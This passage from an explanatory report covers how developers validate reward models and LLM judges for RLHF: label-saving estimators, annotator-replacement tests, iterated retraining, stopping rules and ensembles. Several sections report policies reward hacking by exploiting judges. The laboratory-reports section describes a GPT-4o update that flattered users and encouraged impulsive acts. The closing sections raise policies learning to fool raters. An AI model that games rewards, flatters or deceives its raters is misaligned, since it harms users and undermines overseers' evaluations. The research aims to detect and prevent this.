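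A 1% failure rate is too high for many uses. One badly wrong sentence in 100 might be acceptable in a translation service, but an assistant that gives dangerous medical advice in one of every 100 conversations would be unacceptable. When failures must be very rare, random sampling would take impractically many samples to show that they are rare enough, so the developer also has to search for them deliberately.

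### Using a biased evaluator to save labels

An average improvement takes fewer ratings to measure than a rare failure, and an imperfect evaluator can reduce the number further. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, describe prediction-powered evaluation, which combines a few human ratings with a large number of automatic scores. The developer scores both policies' outputs on many prompts and has people rate a random subset. The estimated improvement is

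$$\hat\delta = \lambda\,\overline{\Delta m}_{\text{unrated}} + \left(\overline{\Delta h}_{\text{rated}} - \lambda\,\overline{\Delta m}_{\text{rated}}\right)$$

where Δ*h* is the difference between the two policies' human scores on one prompt, Δ*m* is the difference between their evaluator scores, and the bars mark averages. The factor λ sets how much weight the evaluator gets.

Suppose people rate 200 prompts and find an average improvement of 1 point. The evaluator's scores rose by 5 points on those prompts and by 6 points on 10,000 others. With λ at 0.5, the estimate is 0.5 × 6 + (1 − 0.5 × 5) = 1.5 points. The evaluator greatly exaggerates the gain, but it also does so on the rated prompts, so most of the bias cancels. The estimate is slightly higher than the human average because the evaluator's scores suggest that the policy happened to improve a little less on the 200 rated prompts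 than it usually does.

The best λ depends on how closely Δ*m* follows Δ*h* from prompt to prompt. If the two are unrelated, the best λ is zero and only the human ratings count. When there are many more unrated prompts than rated ones, the share of human ratings saved is roughly the square of the correlation between Δ*m* and Δ*h*. A correlation of 0.3 saves about 9%. A correlation of 0.5 saves about 25%, so 150 ratings are as informative as 200 would be without the evaluator.

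Gao, Sicilia and Shi tested the method on six sets of WMT translations, with 20 to 200 rated segments and 800 unrated ones. When they calculated 95% confidence intervals from the scores of GEMBA, an LLM judge, without any human ratings, the intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Intervals from the combined method contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human ratings alone. With few ratings, the usual significance test could give too many false positives, and a permutation test was more reliable.

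With human ratings alone, rating the two systems on different segments rather than the same ones increased the variance of the estimate by 16% to 181% on average, depending on the dataset.

The main advantage for a developer is that the evaluator can be biased. It can even be the one the policy was trained on, provided people rate a fresh random sample of the trained policy's outputs. Optimization will probably weaken the correlation and so reduce the savings, but it won't bias the estimate. However, the researchers tested only translation and did not compare a policy before and after training. The method also cannot correct errors that the human raters share.

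### When a judge can replace a rater

A developer may want to use an LLM judge for some of the ratings instead of merely using it to reduce noise. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for this, which needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items that they have all rated:

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, check whether the judge's rating or that annotator's is closer to the ratings of the others. A tie counts for both.
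3. Test whether the judge does significantly better than the annotator after a fixed allowance for the judge's lower cost.
4. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests.

The judge passes if it wins against at least half the annotators. To win, it must be shown to trail the annotator by less than a set allowance, which is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. Suppose the judge is closer on 25 of 100 items, an expert is closer on another 25, and the rest are ties. The two are equally good, so with the allowance of 0.2 the judge wins (*p* = 0.003). If the expert is closer on 30 items and the judge on 20, the gap of 0.1 is within the allowance, but 100 items are too few to establish that (*p* = 0.08), so the judge does not win against that expert.

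On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some kind of prompt. None passed on the tenth, MT-Bench, in which people compare two conversations with a chatbot. That dataset was small, but it is the one most like the comparisons used to train reward models.

The test requires the same people to rate all the items, which is often impossible when thousands of users each contribute a few votes. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human ratings for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how far agreement among the three falls. By default, disagreement may grow by at most 10%. For example, if human agreement is 0.60, disagreement may rise from 0.40 to 0.44, so agreement with the judge included must be reliably above 0.56.

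Omar and colleagues tested 201 pairings of 18 models with 20 datasets. With the default prompt, 35% passed. With each model's best prompt, 47% passed, though trying several prompts also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. On one dataset with known correct answers, 9 combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and 8 of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

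The newer test is unsuitable when people hardly agree. Its tolerance grows with human disagreement, so a judge that answers at random can pass when agreement is below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend a minimum agreement of 0.2, and most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell below that.

Both tests help a developer decide whether a judge can supply more ratings of ordinary outputs, but neither shows that the judge is safe to optimize. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical ratings, the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority's answer. If most raters prefer a confident false answer to a hesitant true one, the ideal judge does too. To decide whether a judge can rate optimized outputs, the developer has to repeat the test on those outputs.

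### When approval expires

The five tests approve a combination of evaluator, policy, prompts and training settings. If any of these changes, some of the tests need repeating:

- **A new policy.** The same COMET-QE reward improved one translation model and ruined another. The new policy needs its own agreement test, trial run and blind ratings.
- **A new domain.** Metrics that do well on news can fail on chemistry or novels. All five tests need repeating, with raters who know the subject.
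- **Stronger optimization.** An evaluator can be nearly harmless at best-of-100 and disastrous at best-of-10,000. The trial run and the blind ratings need repeating at the new strength.
- **A changed evaluator.** A new version, a new prompt for a judge or a different weight in a combined reward can introduce new flaws, so the developer should start again.

Training also changes the policy. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that a reward model learns from the initial model's outputs, few of which deserve high scores, so it becomes less reliable as the policy improves. One remedy is to pause training periodically, have people compare outputs from the current policy, and retrain the reward model.

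Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this remedy over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, they used a 7-billion-parameter gold-standard reward model instead of human raters to label responses to 1,000 prompts. They then trained a much smaller reward model on the labels and optimized a 410-million-parameter policy against it. In the first round, true quality collapsed once the policy had moved far from its starting point. When they restarted the policy each round, quality in the fourth round stayed well above the starting level at similar distances.

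The group got the best results by training each new reward model on the labels from every round so far and restarting from the original policy each time. When they continued from the previous round's policy and trained the reward model on a sample of the old and new labels, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. The models were small and the labels were simulated, so the experiment does not show whether the method works when a policy has learned to mislead its raters.

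*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computers through the screen, also favours retraining. It reports that the WebRL method trains its reward model on the current policy's attempts, which reduces the mismatch that a policy can exploit. The survey still lists the robustness of judges under sustained optimization as an open problem.

### Stopping rules

A developer also needs a rule for when to stop training. The training score cannot provide one, because it can keep rising after quality has begun to fall. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* reports this problem even with small judges that reason before scoring. When a much larger outside judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored the policies trained with these reasoning judges, they reached a higher peak and declined less than policies trained with ordinary judges, but they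 still declined. Stopping near the peak would have helped in both cases, and only the outside judge's scores showed where the peak was.

The developer should base a stopping rule on human ratings or known answers and set it before training begins. For example, people could compare 200 outputs with the starting policy's at regular checkpoints, and the developer could stop the run after two checks without improvement.

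Choosing the checkpoint with the best ratings also makes it look better than it is. With 200 comparisons, the win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. If ten checkpoints were equally good and people rated a separate sample for each, the top-rated one would appear about 5.4 points better than it was, on average. The final blind ratings therefore need new prompts that played no part in choosing the checkpoint.

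### Whether ensembles help

Several reward models may be harder to exploit than one. A cautious developer can use the lowest of their scores instead of the average, so a response that gets 9, 8 and 2 counts as a 2. A policy can then gain from a flaw only if every model has it.

Thomas Coste and colleagues argued in 2023, based on simulated preference labels, that ensembles effectively reduce overoptimization. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used human preferences and found that ensembles reduced the problem, but that policies still found several flaws that all the members shared. One reason is that developers often fine-tune all the members from the same pretrained model, so the members represent text in the same way. Ensembles whose members differed in their pretraining did not eliminate the problem in that paper either.

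Two later experiments had similar results. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded a policy with the combined judgment of several models on school maths problems. The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator, but late in training it kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. Wolf and colleagues averaged the reward models from all their rounds and found no significant improvement over using the latest one alone. With larger reward models, both averaging and using the lowest score worked better and came close to the results of pooling all the labels.

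Another drawback is compute, since every member has to score every output. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that need less of it, such as several scoring layers on one shared model, small add-on modules, or a single model made by averaging the members' weights. These designs save compute partly by sharing more of the model, which may also mean sharing more errors.

The translation results were better for ensembles that mixed different kinds of metric, so ensembles are worth trying when their members differ substantially. An ensemble should still have to pass the same five tests.

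### What laboratories report

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a flawed update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that passed several checks before its release on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive acts. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. The company launched the update and later called that the wrong decision.

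The user trial was a weak check on this reward because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same type of feedback the policy had just been trained to earn. A user who enjoys flattery would have rewarded it in training and approved of it in the trial. A challenge set with pairs of flattering and frank answers would have tested for flattery more directly. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

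Other developers publish different parts of the evidence. A system card from Anthropic has sections on reward-hacking evaluations and a review of training data. Tencent's *Hy-MT3* report compares its translation judge with ten annotators, which is relevant to the first test in the standard. Reward-hacking evaluations of a trained model are closer to the last two tests.

### Three approaches

One view is that developers should validate an evaluator before they train on it. This mainly takes human time. At 54 seconds per segment, the speed in the *Contrastive ESA* trial, the agreement test described above would take 36 hours of rating (2,400 scores). Having three people each rate 300 outputs from the trained policy and 300 from the starting one would take another 27 hours in total. Long answers on specialized subjects would take many times longer. For a large training run, this is still probably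 a small part of the budget.

The more serious objection is that validation tests only existing outputs, and the policy will go on to produce different ones. Supporters of short training rounds conclude that labels are better used to correct the reward model as the policy changes. The results of Wolf and colleagues support them, since each new set of labels came from the latest policy's outputs. But the same experiment also supports validating the reward model before training, because a badly overoptimized policy was hard to repair. Short rounds can also fail unnoticed if the policy learns to fool the raters who supply the new labels.

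Others would avoid learned evaluators wherever a program can check the answer, as is often possible in maths and coding. Gehrmann describes this as a possible parallel path and notes that training on checkable problems has produced reasoning abilities that carry over to other tasks. The reward still needs testing, as Wen and colleagues showed with a programming reward that used two tests. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, every problem had a known integer answer, but an LLM judge compared the policy's answer with it, and the policy learned to exploit the judge.

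These approaches work best in combination. Programs should check whatever they can, such as whether a translation is in the right language. For everything else, developers should run the five tests before the first round of training, then train in short rounds with fresh labels. How much validation to require depends on how much harm a failure would do. A developer who can discard a faulty policy may reasonably learn from a trial run, but a policy that millions of people will use needs the full set of tests first.

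### How far translation is a guide

Much of the evidence for this standard comes from translation, where conditions are unusually favourable. The goal is fairly narrow, the source text limits what a correct translation can say, and professional translators, given enough time, can usually find an invented sentence or a wrong number.

An assistant has to satisfy many goals at once, and people disagree about some of them. Gehrmann notes that raters' culture and experience can change their preferences drastically, and that experts who can judge long answers are hard to hire. Honesty is even harder to judge than truth, because the rater needs to know the subject and also whether the model had information that contradicts what it wrote, which the answer itself may not show.

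The failures of translation metrics are therefore better evidence about honesty evaluators than their successes are. If a metric that agrees well with professional translators can still give high scores to text in the wrong language, an honesty evaluator trained on less reliable ratings deserves at least as much suspicion. But a translation metric that stays reliable under optimization, as BLEURT did in MBR decoding, gives little reason to expect the same of a reward model for honesty.

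The first four tests are fairly easy to adapt to alignment, at least where people can supply reliable labels. The fifth is the weakest because it depends on blind raters recognizing failures. Developers can partly address this by using questions whose answers they know but the raters don't, as Wen and colleagues did. For questions that nobody can yet answer reliably, the fifth test can show that people prefer the trained policy's answers, but not that those answers are more honest.
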